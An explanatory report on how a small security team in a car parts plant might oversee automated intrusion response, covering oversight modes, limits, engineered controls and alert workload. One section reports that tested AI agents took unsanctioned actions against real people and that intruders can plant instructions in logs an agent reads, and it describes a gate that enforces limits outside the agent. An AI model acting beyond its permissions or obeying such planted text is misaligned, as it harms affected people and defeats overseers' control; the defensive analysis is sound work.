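*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of defence, which includes the safety constraints missing from the KTH study. Its software keeps changing the network addresses of industrial devices so that an intruder's map of the network goes out of date. Each change can delay control messages and briefly leave a valve in the wrong position. Before each change, the software therefore uses a digital twin, a model of the physical process, to forecast how the process will behave. If the forecast tank level or water acidity, with a margin for error, falls outside its safe range, the software keeps the old addresses.

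In 50 half-hour simulations based on a water-treatment testbed, the researchers' system had no safety violations, while an earlier learned method without the check had five. The check weakened the defence only slightly. An intruder's probes found a live device 14.8% of the time, compared with 12.4% under the earlier method and 99.5% when the addresses never changed.

Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues calculate that, even after fifty runs without a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as 5.8% of runs at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be about one violation in 17 runs, or one every nine hours of operation, which no factory would accept. They also simulated the physical process, so the figures depend on how well the simulator matches real equipment.

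The idea may not transfer easily to intrusion response. When the twin rejects an address change, the plant runs as before and loses very little, but if it rejected the isolation of a PLC under attack, the intruder would stay connected. A twin of the paint oven could show that blocking the maintenance computer would hide the airflow readings, but someone would still have to think of cutting off the outside login first, as the control engineer did.

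Another approach is to limit how much disruption the software may cause. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) sets budgets for downtime and for responses to false alarms, and calls for a way to escalate when a budget runs out. Its tests used a simulated office network, and the researchers claim no mathematical guarantee of safety. The approach could appeal to a plant because a person would take over after a certain number of mistakes. But mistaken responses can be identified automatically only in a simulation. In a factory, an analyst would have to investigate enough responses to keep the count accurate, which would use up some of the time that automation saved.

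### What a supervisor can still change

None of these experiments included a human supervisor, so they provide little evidence of how well supervision works. That depends partly on the action, because being able to reverse an action gives an analyst real authority only when reversing it also undoes most of the damage. She can quickly lift a mistaken block, but if the software reboots an oven's PLC, she cannot save the parts that were inside.

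The analyst also needs to know why the software acted. Pogorelec suggests displaying the KTH study's belief tracking on a console, without any reinforcement learning. The analyst would see, for example, a 70% chance that the engineering workstation is exploited. If she knew that a colleague was using the workstation for an unusual update, she could discount the figure and stop the reset. The same display would help someone who had to approve the reset beforehand, so a plant could adopt it before deciding whether to require approval.

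People keep broader control by setting the software's goals, as Kephart and Chess intended. With the threshold rule, an engineer can raise the cost of interrupting the oven and work out on paper when the software will act. With a learned policy, the plant would have to retrain the software with the new cost and then test it to find out what had changed.

Supervision also requires someone to be on duty. The example plant's three analysts cannot cover every hour, so its managers have to decide in advance what the software may do when no analyst is working.

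## The case for setting limits in advance and automating within them

Some people would make that advance decision the main form of oversight, by day as well as at night. They argue that people judge best when they have time to study drawings, run tests and debate, which an attack rarely allows. In the car parts plant, the control engineers, analysts and shift supervisors might agree before any attack that software may isolate a camera for up to two hours, without asking anyone, if the camera tries to contact a PLC. Such an action is pre-authorised, meaning that people have approved it in advance for stated conditions and within stated limits.

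Security testers already work within limits set in advance. Slides from CAE Community, an American network of colleges that teach cybersecurity, quote NIST's definition of "rules of engagement". These rules authorize a team testing a network to carry out defined activities without seeking permission again.

### What happens if the software is wrong

Most computer users have accepted some pre-authorised defences for years. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) gives the example of antivirus software, which deals with malicious files without asking the user. The laboratory calls such actions "low-regret" because they are unlikely to break anything.

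CISA's *Applying Low Regret Methodology for Response to Indicators White Paper* applies the idea to threat intelligence, meaning shared lists of internet addresses, files and other signs of known attackers. CISA calls an automatic response low-regret if it would almost certainly not disrupt operations, even if the intelligence turned out to be wrong, and high-regret if it might affect them. CISA has since archived the paper, so it may not reflect the agency's current policy, but the definition is still useful.

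Setting limits in advance is useful because it does not depend on how accurate the detector is. Suppose a detector is right only one time in ten when it flags an outside address. If no machine in the plant has ever needed the flagged addresses, the nine mistaken blocks do no harm, so the plant can automate the blocking. This reasoning does not extend to the address from which the robot supplier connects, because blocking it could leave a broken robot without help.

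The same action can be low-regret in one case and high-regret in another. In *Low-Regret Response Actions*, Watson and Hancock (2018) tell organisations to ask when an action is low-regret, rather than what to automate. The answer depends on local knowledge, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory expects each organisation to weigh benefit against regret for itself.

### Four modes of oversight

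Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose criteria for choosing how much oversight an AI system needs in critical infrastructure. If the system's design assures safety, they would keep humans out of the loop for routine operation and for physical corrections too fast for people, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds. They would put humans on the loop for steady operation, where someone must be able to take over if the AI misreads the situation. They would put humans in the loop for decisions where a mistake could cause major harm, such as restoring or reconfiguring a service.

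Sharma and Pursiainen recommend their fourth mode, human-in-command, for crises and disaster recovery, when somebody has to make trade-offs and answer for them politically, legally and ethically. In this mode, people set the goals, safety limits, rules of engagement and thresholds for escalation, and the AI works only within them.

Human-in-command differs from the other modes because it concerns who writes the rules rather than who approves a particular action. A plant could have people in command of all its security software and still let the software block cameras without supervision. Sharma and Pursiainen expect plants to combine modes or switch between them as conditions change. Their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and it is mostly about robots in sectors such as energy and water, so applying it to a laptop in a car parts plant means extending it.

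### Seven actions in the example plant

The table below shows how the example plant might assign the modes. The ratings are assumptions, and another plant could reasonably choose differently. "Time before harm" is how long the plant could probably delay the action before the attack it is meant to stop did damage.

| Action | Reversible? | Devices affected | Effect on production | Time before harm | Mode |
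|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a duplicate alert | Yes | None | None | Hours or days | Out of the loop |
| Blocking a new outside connection | Yes, in seconds | One | None if no machine relies on it | Minutes | Out of the loop |
| Ending a vendor's remote session | Mostly, as the vendor can log in again | One to a few | May delay a repair | Minutes, or seconds once commands start | On the loop |
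| Isolating an engineering laptop | Yes, unless it is sending a program to a PLC | One | Usually none | Minutes | On the loop, but in the loop during a program transfer |
| Isolating an operator screen | The block is, a missed alarm is not | One screen, showing a whole line | Operators lose sight of the line | Minutes to hours | In the loop |
| Changing a PLC program | Only with a tested backup, and often a restart | One PLC and its machines | May stop the line | Varies | In the loop, with two signatures |
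| Altering a safety system | An injury is not | Everything the system protects | May endanger workers | People can stop the machines instead | People only |

Even for the first row, the plant would have to define "duplicate" narrowly, for instance as an alert with the same device and cause as another that is still open, because an analyst can reopen a closed alert only if she sees it.

The operator screen is a harder case. The software can restore the connection in seconds, but the operators may have missed an alarm in the meantime. Recovery from a larger disruption takes longer because, according to the training organisation SANS, staff have to check the state of devices and the process, and coordinate with safety personnel, before they bring industrial systems back. Many plants also don't know how well they would manage without central control. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*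 (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a SANS survey of 696 practitioners, in which only 15% said their critical processes could run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours and another 40% did not know. Losing one screen is much less serious than losing all central control, but a plant that has never practised working without either should be slow to let software disconnect a screen.

A defensive change to a PLC program would usually restore the last approved version. That could stop an attack, but it could also undo a legitimate repair made the same afternoon, so a control engineer should review the change first.

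Sharma and Pursiainen do not include a mode for actions that software should never take, even with approval. The example plant adds this restriction for its safety system by giving the security software no means of changing that system. The software can report a suspicious connection, and people decide what to do about it.

Operators and technicians should help fill in the table, since they know which screens and connections they use in practice. There is weak evidence that involving them helps more generally. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that organisations that included frontline technicians in exercises were nearly 1.7 times as likely to say they were well prepared, but well-run organisations may be more likely both to include technicians and to be well prepared.

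### Limits on what the software may do

Kephart and Chess's warning that software magnifies mistakes in its instructions applies to pre-authorised actions too, so the plant needs further limits.

The first limit is a list of permitted actions. A list of forbidden actions would be shorter, but it would allow any action its writers forgot to include. For example, an agent forbidden to isolate a PLC could have the same effect by changing the PLC's network address.

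A cap on the number of devices isolated per hour limits the damage a bad rule can do. Suppose 400 barcode scanners receive an update one night and start contacting a new server. A rule against unfamiliar connections could isolate all 400 within a minute, and the plant would lose track of its parts. With a cap of five, the software isolates five scanners, stops and calls the analyst. The cap would also stop the software partway through a real outbreak, and an intruder might use it up with decoys. Reaching the cap must therefore alert someone who can raise it, even at night.

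Isolations should also expire unless a person confirms them. If they last two hours by default, a forgotten block can't keep a technician's laptop off the network for months. But a correct block expires too, which could let an intruder back in overnight when nobody is awake to confirm it. The expiry time has to be longer than the plant might ever take to respond, and the software should keep calling people as the deadline approaches.

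A staged rollout catches mistakes that did not show up in testing. At first, the software might only record what it would have done, so that analysts can compare its choices with their own. It could then act on cameras in one hall, and later on laptops. Guidance on AI agents published in May 2026 by CISA (2026) and partner agencies recommends starting with lower-risk tasks and expanding gradually, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). The plant should not expand too quickly. If mistakes are independent, 30 correct blocks in a row are still compatible with an error rate as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 correct blocks in a row.

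The rules also have to vary with the state of production. Unfamiliar laptops are normal during a maintenance window but suspicious during a night shift. Blocking the oven's maintenance computer is fairly safe when the oven is empty but dangerous when it holds a batch. An intruder could loosen the rules by making the plant appear to be under maintenance, so the software should check the state against more than one source, such as the production schedule and a switch that the operator sets, and ask a person if the sources conflict.

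CISA's earlier advice to give AI its own identity in the logs also helps the plant enforce these limits. If the software acts through the analyst's account, it can do everything she can, whereas the plant can give a separate account only the permissions on the list. A separate account therefore reduces two of the risks CISA names for AI agents, privilege escalation (gaining more access than intended) and gaps in accountability.

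Finally, people need a manual stop that works even if the software is malfunctioning. It could disable the software's account at the network switches, so that no new commands get through. Existing blocks should stay in place until someone reviews them, because lifting them all at once might release an intruder. An attacker could also trigger the stop, so using it should set off an alarm.

### When nobody answers

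Any rule that requires approval also needs to specify what happens if no one answers. The software can act anyway, hold, or take a smaller step.

Letting the software act on its own makes sense when staff can easily reverse the action and the attack could do damage within minutes. Waiting for a person makes sense when a mistaken action would probably do more harm than the attack could do before someone arrives. A plant can estimate the harm from waiting and from a mistaken action, but its choice also affects how attackers behave. Intruders will come at night if the software always waits then, and if it always acts, someone who wants to stop production only has to look suspicious enough to trigger it.

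A smaller step often avoids the worst results of both isolating a device and waiting for a person. If a laptop is sending a program to a PLC, the software could block the laptop's connections to every other controller instead of isolating it completely. This does not protect the first PLC, but it stops an intruder from using the laptop to reach the other controllers while a person decides whether to interrupt the transfer.

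What the software does when nobody answers can also turn human approval into automatic response without anyone noticing. If it requests approval and acts after five minutes of silence, the plant has automatic response with a five-minute delay whenever nobody is awake to answer. Managers should judge it as such.

### A vendor session at 3 a.m.

Suppose the robot supplier can log in to the example plant remotely to fix faults. Under the plant's rules, the software pages the analyst on call and the shift supervisor when an unbooked session starts. If the session reaches beyond the supplier's own robots, the software confines it. The software ends the session if the user tries to change a program or if nobody answers the page within ten minutes.

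| Time | What happens | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | Someone logs in with the supplier's account and the right password | The software finds no booking, records the session and pages both people |
| 3:03 | The user reads a welding robot's fault log, as a technician might | The software waits |
| 3:05 | The user starts probing addresses in the paint shop | The software blocks the session from everything outside the welding cell |
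| 3:06 | The user requests permission to change a robot's program | The software ends the session before a transfer starts and suspends the account for two hours |
| 3:07 | The software finds that the user had also connected to the welding cell's operator screen | It proposes isolating the screen, gets no answer and holds |
| 3:10 | The supervisor sees the page and walks to the welding cell | She checks that the screen matches what the robots are doing, and leaves it on |
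| 3:14 | A man who sounds like the supplier's usual technician phones to ask for access | She hangs up and calls the number in the supplier's contract |
| 3:19 | The supplier's duty desk says that none of its staff is working on the plant | She confirms the suspension, which now has no expiry time |
| 3:25 | The analyst logs in | She suspends the supplier's other accounts and asks a control engineer to check the robots' programs |

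The software did the urgent work in the first six minutes, and people made the decisions that depended on what was happening on the factory floor. The supervisor was right to be wary of the phone call. Plants often approve after-hours remote access once someone recognises the caller's voice, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), which describes another SANS survey. One in five respondents had encountered attempts to trick site staff with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people).

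If the user had been a real technician who forgot to book, the plant would have lost perhaps 20 minutes of repair time, a minor delay unless the broken robot was holding up the line. The rules would have been much less effective against an intruder who came during a booked visit and behaved like a technician, because they rely heavily on the calendar and what the supplier usually does.

### AI that can already change settings

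Some plants have already connected AI to their controllers, though mostly for production rather than security. In the survey, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the systems already in operation, 26% could send data or commands to the controls, usually through the cloud. Another 26% of respondents did not know whether theirs could. Help Net Security does not give the sample size, and the 696 practitioners responded to the other SANS survey.

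The announcement for SANS's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) treats write access as a security exposure, but these figures don't show that plants let AI respond to attacks by itself, because they would also include a tool that adjusts an oven to save gas. In security, plants use AI mostly for monitoring. The survey that Nozomi Networks co-sponsored found that 33.8% of respondents used it for detecting threats and raising alerts, and 22.2% for incident response and triage, which includes sorting alerts for people.

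The uncertainty about write access is worrying in itself, since nobody can limit a connection they don't know about. It often arises because one company supplies the AI, another hosts it and a third makes the equipment. According to the survey report, no single party documents whether the combination can send commands.

Michael Hoffman, who wrote the report, recommends checking the AI's settings the way control systems already check an operator's. The checks sit between the AI and the controller. The following example uses assumed numbers to show how they might work in the paint oven.

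| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| Reject values outside the equipment's limits | The oven is built for up to 220°C, so the check refuses 240°C |
| Cap how fast a value can change | A rise from 175°C to 185°C takes five minutes, at 2°C a minute |
| Flag values outside the normal range | 200°C is possible but unusual, so the check alerts the operator |
| Require a person to approve safety-related changes | An engineer must approve a lower minimum fan speed, because the fans remove solvent vapour |

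These checks would catch bad commands from either a faulty production tool or an intruder who had taken it over, because they test the command regardless of the reason for it. They would miss a harmful setting within the normal range, such as a temperature slightly too low to cure the paint. A security tool needs somewhat different checks, because a command to isolate a device contains no temperature to compare with a normal range. The cap on isolations serves a similar purpose to the cap on the rate of change.

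### Why the model must not enforce its own limits

The simplest way to limit an agent is to write the rule into its instructions, for example "never isolate more than five devices per hour". The agent may follow this nearly all the time, but a language model can misread an instruction or lose count, and an intruder can hide new instructions in a log entry the agent reads. In its *Incident Report* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that agents it was testing under deliberately permissive conditions took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute now advises testers not to rely on the model itself to respect its boundaries.

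The example plant could instead put a small fixed-rule program, a gate, between the agent and the network switches. When the agent asks to isolate a scanner, the gate checks that the action is on the list, counts the isolations in the past hour and looks up the state of production. If the request is within the limits, the gate sets an expiry time and passes the command to the switch. The agent has no password for the switches, so it can't go around the gate, and the gate refuses a sixth isolation in an hour whatever reasons the agent gives.

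The gate must also get its facts independently of the agent. If the rule covers only unbooked vendor sessions, the gate should read the maintenance calendar itself. If it relies on the agent's report that a session is unbooked, the agent is still enforcing its own limit.

Engineers already build similar protection around other equipment. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC on putting non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a former president of the International Society of Automation, says that if a plant's network allows only listed connections, it will block an AI tool that tries to communicate outside its zone.

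A gate cannot check whether a permitted action is sensible, so the agent could isolate the wrong scanner five times an hour and stay within every limit. The plant also has to test the gate, and few plants seem to have tested the protections they already have. Just over a third of respondents to the Nozomi Networks survey had controls to protect AI tools from manipulation and similar attacks, and only 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them.

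### Outdated lists and accumulating actions

Critics can object that a plant changes faster than its device table is updated. A camera that once only watched a doorway may now check the paint for defects, so isolating it would stop the line. If the table still lists it as an ordinary camera, the software will isolate it without asking anyone. Many plants would struggle to notice that the entry was out of date. In the SANS survey of practitioners, only 13% claimed full visibility of their IT and OT systems across the stages of an attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). In the same survey, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe risk, as Help Net Security reports, so those employees may be the only people who know some of what the table should contain.

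Supporters can tie the table to change management. An engineer who gave the camera a new job would have to reclassify it before the change went live, and every entry would have a review date. The software would need approval before acting on any device with an expired or missing entry. This is safer, but it sends work back to the three analysts, and a plant with poor records would require approval for nearly everything.

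Regular reviews also can't cover events that nobody imagined. Sharma and Pursiainen stress that AI handles real surprises badly, and rules written in advance have the same weakness. They want people to take command in such cases, but admit that stress and too much information impair human judgement too. Whoever writes the rules can at least specify when to stop relying on them, for example when the software reaches its cap or two sources disagree about the state of production.

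Critics can also point out that small permitted actions may add up to a large one. The software might isolate one of two servers that send work orders to the presses, which does no harm because the other takes over. An hour later, it isolates the second server for an equally good reason, and the presses stop. The hourly cap doesn't help much, since the software could carry out 32 isolations over an eight-hour night without reaching five in any hour.

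The plant needs limits on the combined effect of isolations, such as a maximum for the whole night, a separate maximum for each production line and a rule against isolating both members of a backup pair. The gate would check each request against everything already isolated, including devices people had disconnected by hand. It could then refuse to isolate the second server, but only if someone had recorded that the two servers were a pair.

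## The case for designing plants that need fewer security decisions

The arguments so far have been about who should make security decisions. Some engineers would rather reduce the number of decisions needed. They argue that a plant can keep adding devices without adding live decisions if its network carries only the messages each device needs, and if physical limits prevent serious harm even when software fails or an intruder takes it over.

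The paint oven shows the appeal of needing fewer security decisions. The maintenance computer that sent new settings to the oven's PLC only needed to read temperatures. If the plant had given it read-only access, the PLC would have rejected the new settings and the operator would have kept her airflow readings. Somebody would still have had to deal with the outside login, but much less would have been at stake.

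Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, has made the main statement of this position and calls its approach cyber-informed engineering. In *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, Lampe and Gold (2025) ask control engineers to begin with the physical damage a capable attacker could do, then change the design to prevent or limit that damage. The engineers don't have to become security experts. They turn "what if" questions into "even if" requirements. For example, "what if someone changes the oven's settings?" becomes "the oven must stay safe even if someone changes its settings".

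Wright and Sachs (2023), in *Engineering-In Cybersecurity*, rank the possible measures on a scale borrowed from workplace safety. The most effective is to eliminate the digital function that makes the harm possible, though they concede this is rarely an option. They rank replacing the function with something less dangerous second, followed by adding an engineered control such as a manual override, and then writing a policy or procedure. A rule that someone must approve every change to the oven is a procedure, so it ranks low. Approval can still be useful. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* presents the approach as a complement to existing security practice, and a plant could combine it with any of the other three positions.

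### Physical limits

Conklin's *Use of Cyber-Informed Engineering for digital risk mitigation* defines engineered controls as design features that remove avenues of attack or limit the consequences. These controls protect the process itself, whereas firewalls and encryption protect data and networks. Lampe and Gold describe three forms, and the table gives imagined examples for the paint line.

| Form | How it works | On the paint line |
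|---|---|---|
| Direct replacement | A physical mechanism takes over a job from software | Small switches on the conveyor's motor drive set its top speed |
| Redundancy | A physical mechanism works alongside the software | The heater runs only if the PLC calls for heat and an airflow switch confirms that the fans are working |
| Boundary | A physical mechanism acts at a threshold, whatever the software does | A thermostat with no network connection cuts the heater at 220°C |

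Lampe and Gold use motor drives as one example. Many newer drives take their settings from a software tool, so an intruder who got in through a maintenance contract could change them. The intruder would have to be standing at the drive to change settings controlled by physical switches.

With the thermostat and airflow switch fitted, a strange command to the oven is more likely to ruin a batch of parts than to injure anyone, so the alert can wait for an engineer. These devices don't protect quality, though, and a faulty thermostat could stop the line even without an intruder.

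Many machines already have safety systems that do this kind of work, but these help against an intruder only if he can't reach them by the same route as the controller. Lampe and Gold warn that many safety functions are themselves becoming digital. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) advises plants to separate control systems from safety systems on the network. (Zero trust means that users and devices must keep proving they should have access, even when they are already inside the network.) The guide's examples of malware built for industrial systems include Trisis, which targeted safety controllers.

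Lampe and Gold admit that engineered controls scale poorly, because engineers often design each one for a specific situation. A plant with 20,000 devices couldn't fit a custom mechanism to every one, but most of them are things like cameras and barcode scanners, which can't injure anyone. Engineers would identify the few dozen machines that could do serious harm, fit controls to those, and rely on network security for the rest.

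The design would also have to specify what a machine should do when it reaches its limits. Lampe and Gold point out that shutting down may give the attacker what he wanted, and suggest switching to a reduced mode that engineers have already tested. A paint line, for example, might continue at half speed with fixed settings. They also recommend planning for "A Day Without Automation", which would show whether the night shift could manage without it.

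### Zones and one-way connections

Under IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial security, plants divide their networks into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs. Traffic between zones passes through controlled connections called conduits. In the example plant, the welding cell and the paint shop would be separate zones. A welding robot doesn't need to communicate with the oven, so no rule would permit that traffic.

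In the 3 a.m. vendor session, the firewall would therefore have refused the user's first probe of the paint shop. The refusal would still be worth an alert, because it suggests that an unauthorized person is using the supplier's account, but nobody would have had to decide anything to protect the paint shop.

CISA adds that each zone should be able to keep its critical functions running without outside networks. Isolating a zone by mistake then does less harm. For example, if the paint line can finish its batch without the scheduling server, an analyst or a program can disconnect the line from the office network with much less risk.

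Zones become less effective over time, however. CISA warns that staff misconfigure them and that overly permissive rules undermine them. If an engineer opens a connection between two zones for a repair and forgets to close it, the zones stay joined until somebody notices.

Lampe and Gold apply the same idea inside the controller. A PLC stores each reading or setting as a separate data element, which may be readable and writable by default. They want engineers to make an element read-only if nothing on the network should ever change it. This prevents anyone on the network, including an intruder with a valid password, from overwriting the oven's airflow reading.

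A one-way gateway, or data diode, is stricter still because its hardware lets data travel in only one direction. The example plant could use one to copy production records from the factory floor to the office. No command could come back through it, so nobody would need to judge whether such a command was legitimate.

Work orders, updates and supplier sessions still have to get in. If the plant closes every network route, people will carry files in on memory sticks, which CISA describes as a significant route for attackers into isolated systems. The diode therefore removes security decisions at one connection but may add some at another.

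### One policy for each type of device

A plant can also limit individual devices. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, also known as RFC 8520, start from the observation that a device built for one purpose usually needs only a few connections. Its manufacturer can list them, and the network can refuse the rest. For a new barcode scanner, this would work as follows:

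1. The scanner joins the network and sends a web address that identifies its type.
2. A program called the MUD manager downloads the manufacturer's file from that address and checks its digital signature.
3. The file lists the necessary connections in general terms, such as "my controller". The plant supplies the actual address, in this case that of the server that collects the scans.
4. The manager configures the nearest network switch to allow those connections and no others.

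The files are "not directives, but suggestions", so the plant's network administrator makes the final decision. If the factory network has no internet connection, the plant can import the files by other means.

The saving comes from the fact that devices of the same type share a policy. Suppose the plant's 20,000 devices are of 60 types, or about 333 devices per type. Staff then have 60 policies to review, plus exceptions for devices that do something unusual. If a policy takes four hours to review and an exception takes half an hour, the figures are:

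| Devices needing an exception | Exceptions | Hours for policies | Hours for exceptions | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| 2% | 400 | 240 | 200 | 440 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 240 | 1,000 | 1,240 |

Reviewing all 20,000 devices individually at half an hour each would take 10,000 hours, so even the case in the last row saves a lot of time. But once exceptions are common, they take far more time than the policies do, so a plant that wants to save work should standardise its equipment first.

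Policies also change when devices do. In the earlier example, 400 scanners receive an update one night and start contacting a new server. Under this scheme, the manufacturer would publish a new file, and Lear and colleagues want the manager to get an administrator's approval before accepting it. The administrator makes one decision for all 400 scanners, during working hours. But if the update arrives before she has approved the file, none of the 400 can reach the new server.

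The scheme is not meant for general-purpose computers such as the plant engineers' laptops, because no manufacturer can predict what their owners will do with them. An intruder might also pass off a device as a scanner to gain a scanner's access. Lear and colleagues therefore advise against giving devices extra access unless they identify themselves securely, for instance with a certificate.

### Certificates and updates

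Someone has to issue and renew those certificates. *Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)*, standard RFC 8995 by Pritikin, Richardson and colleagues, specifies an automatic way to enrol new devices. The manufacturer installs a certificate in each device before it ships and runs a service that authorises the enrolment. The method also covers limited or disconnected networks, which are common in factories.

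OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, allows a central certificate manager to handle renewals. A machine can request a new certificate, or the manager can send one before the old one expires.

The alternative is a great deal of tedious work. Suppose each device has one certificate that lasts a year, and renewing it by hand takes ten minutes:

20,000 × 10 minutes = 200,000 minutes, or about 3,300 hours a year.

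At 1,700 working hours per person, that is the work of roughly two full-time people, or two-thirds of the plant's security team. If the certificates lasted only 47 days, staff would renew each one nearly eight times a year, which would take about 26,000 hours, or 15 people.

The limits on certificates for public websites do not apply to the private ones that a factory issues to its own machines, so the plant can choose a lifetime that suits its maintenance schedule. With a shorter lifetime, a stolen certificate stops working sooner, but people have more work to do, even with automation. If 1% of automatic renewals fail, yearly certificates produce 200 failures a year for people to sort out, and 47-day certificates produce about 1,550.

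Plants can also make a failed certificate renewal less harmful. CISA says that signing messages is generally safer than encrypting them, because an expired certificate will not halt operations if the messages stay readable. However, the receiving machines would have to accept messages signed with an expired certificate and raise an alarm. Accepting these messages would also help an intruder who has an old certificate.

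Software can handle much of the updating too. For the 400 scanners, it might install a new version on five spare units, then on 20 working scanners in Sunday's maintenance window, and on the rest a week later if those 20 still work. People approve the update once and decide in advance what would stop it. CISA acknowledges that testing outside production is not always feasible, and suggests asking suppliers how they tested the update. It also wants remote-access systems and devices at the network's edge updated more often than other equipment.

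A program that approves updates when devices still work afterward needs a careful definition of "still work." Lampe and Gold describe an update that changes how often a tank-level sensor reports, which could overload the network and delay an alarm. A program that only checked whether the sensor was online would approve the update for every tank, so a control engineer has to specify what the program should check.

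### Equipment that cannot take part

Much of this assumes modern equipment. CISA's April 2026 guide, published with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State, calls the blanket use of office-style zero trust in OT "neither reasonable nor feasible". Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption. Old devices may use proprietary protocols that ordinary security tools can't interpret, and active scans may knock them offline.

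The guide recommends compensating controls for such equipment, meaning protections around a device that can't protect itself. One is a jump host, a hardened computer that every remote user has to go through. It can require a second proof of identity even if the PLC behind it accepts commands from anyone. Other controls include restricting the device's connections, monitoring its traffic from outside and locking the cabinet it sits in.

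The guide also suggests putting a gateway in front of old equipment. If the conveyor's controller dates from 2012 and can't encrypt, the gateway can encrypt and authenticate its traffic with the rest of the plant. The short cable between the gateway and the controller stays unprotected, so the two should share a locked cabinet. The gateway is also one more device to update, and if it fails, the controller loses its connection. Where possible, a plant would want one gateway for a whole cell of old machines, since one per machine would add a lot of upkeep.

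CISA expects plants to replace old equipment gradually, by asking for security features whenever they buy something new. If the example plant replaces each device every 15 years, it buys about 1,300 a year, and two-thirds of its equipment will still be old after five years. Supporters can reply that the plant could start with the equipment that connects zones, which would protect many old devices at once.

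### Unknown devices, exceptions and bad policies

Staff can't write a policy for a device they don't know about. Kraus (2026) reports in *OT Security in 2026* that 57% of organisations in Germany, 54% in the United States and 33% elsewhere have fully automated inventories of their OT equipment. He is a marketing executive at AMDT, which sells software for this kind of tracking, and he gives no sample size or method. CISA notes that automated tools may find only part of the equipment, particularly in highly segmented networks, and that covering every segment can cost too much. Segmenting a network to protect a plant therefore also makes its equipment harder to list.

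Evidence on the adoption of device declarations is even thinner. In 2019, when their scheme was new, Lear and colleagues expected that a great many devices would not support it. Engineered controls may not have a settled place in official guidance either, since *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering* (Lampe, 2026) was still proposing ways to fill a gap in NIST's catalogue of security measures.

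If a device declares nothing, the plant can write the policy itself. It might record the device's traffic for a month and permit whatever it sees, but a month may be too short. Suppose the plant's motor drives contact a backup controller only when the main one fails. The policy would leave out the backup, and nothing would go wrong until the main controller failed and the policy blocked every drive of that type from reaching the backup. CISA similarly warns that detection tools that learn normal traffic need a learning period covering every mode of operation. Supporters would have a control engineer check the policy against the design documents, try it on a few drives, and switch off the main controller during a maintenance window to confirm that the drives can reach the backup. This takes longer than four hours but is needed only once per device type.

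Maintenance regularly requires exceptions. A technician replacing a drive may need to connect a laptop that no policy covers, and a supplier may need access to three zones to trace one fault. CISA says that emergency access is "non-negotiable", because security must not keep staff from a machine they need to make safe. It recommends time-limited access and strictly audited emergency accounts. Expiry keeps exceptions from accumulating, but someone still has to grant each one, often in a hurry.

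The most serious objection is that an intruder may not need any forbidden connections. CISA warns that attackers increasingly use the legitimate tools already on a network and imitate normal work. At ten past two on that Tuesday night, the engineering laptop was using a connection that the plant has to permit because control engineers need it to program the conveyor. The plant could require engineers to book programming sessions, or use the key on the PLC to block programming at other times. Either would stop many intruders. But if the session is booked and someone has turned the key to allow programming, a person still has to find out who is using the laptop.

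## How many decisions a small team can handle

A small team's workload depends on how many decisions reach it each hour and how long each one takes. Finding out who is using an engineering laptop, for example, takes an analyst several minutes. The number of devices alone is a poor guide to workload, because a plant could have 20,000 sensors that hardly ever raise an alert, or 500 badly configured computers that keep three people busy all week.

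### Alerts, cases and hours

Assume that the example plant gets one alert a day for every 100 devices and that an analyst needs 15 minutes to judge an alert. Then 20,000 devices produce 200 alerts a day, and

200 × 15 minutes = 50 hours of work a day.

Three analysts with six usable hours each have 18 hours in total, enough to review 72 of 200 alerts at 15 minutes each. Software has to close the other 128, or 64% of the total. Any that it leaves open go unread, which has much the same effect as closing them.

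This estimate is optimistic because alerts also arrive at weekends. Three people working five days a week have 90 usable hours, but a week's alerts take 350 hours to judge, so the team could judge only about a quarter of them.

Grouping alerts into cases can greatly reduce the work. If software puts ten alerts into each case, and a case takes the same 15 minutes as a single alert, the plant needs five hours of work a day instead of 50.

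| Devices | Alerts a day | Hours if judged singly | Hours if grouped in tens | Hours available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200 | 50 | 5 | 18 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 25 | 18 |

With 100,000 devices, there are too many cases for the team to handle, even after grouping. The plant would need two more analysts, a network that produces fewer alerts, or software that closes 28 of the 100 daily cases.

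The time saved by grouping alerts depends on the analyst trusting the groups. If she spends 15 minutes on the first alert in a case and five minutes on each of the other nine, the case takes an hour, and 20 cases take 20 hours, which is more than the team has. If she reads only the summary, she relies on software to have grouped the alerts correctly. Suppose nine alerts come from barcode scanners after an update and the tenth comes from an intruder using one of those scanners. If she closes the case as a harmless update, she also dismisses the alert about the intruder.

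### What security teams report

*Anatomy of a Cyber World* (2026), by the security company Kaspersky, describes the company's managed detection service, whose staff watch customers' systems around the clock. In 2025 the service generated about 400,000 alerts. Software closed nearly 24% of them, and analysts handled about 300,000. The analysts dismissed some 87% of those as needing no action, and the rest led to about 21,000 incidents that Kaspersky reported to customers.

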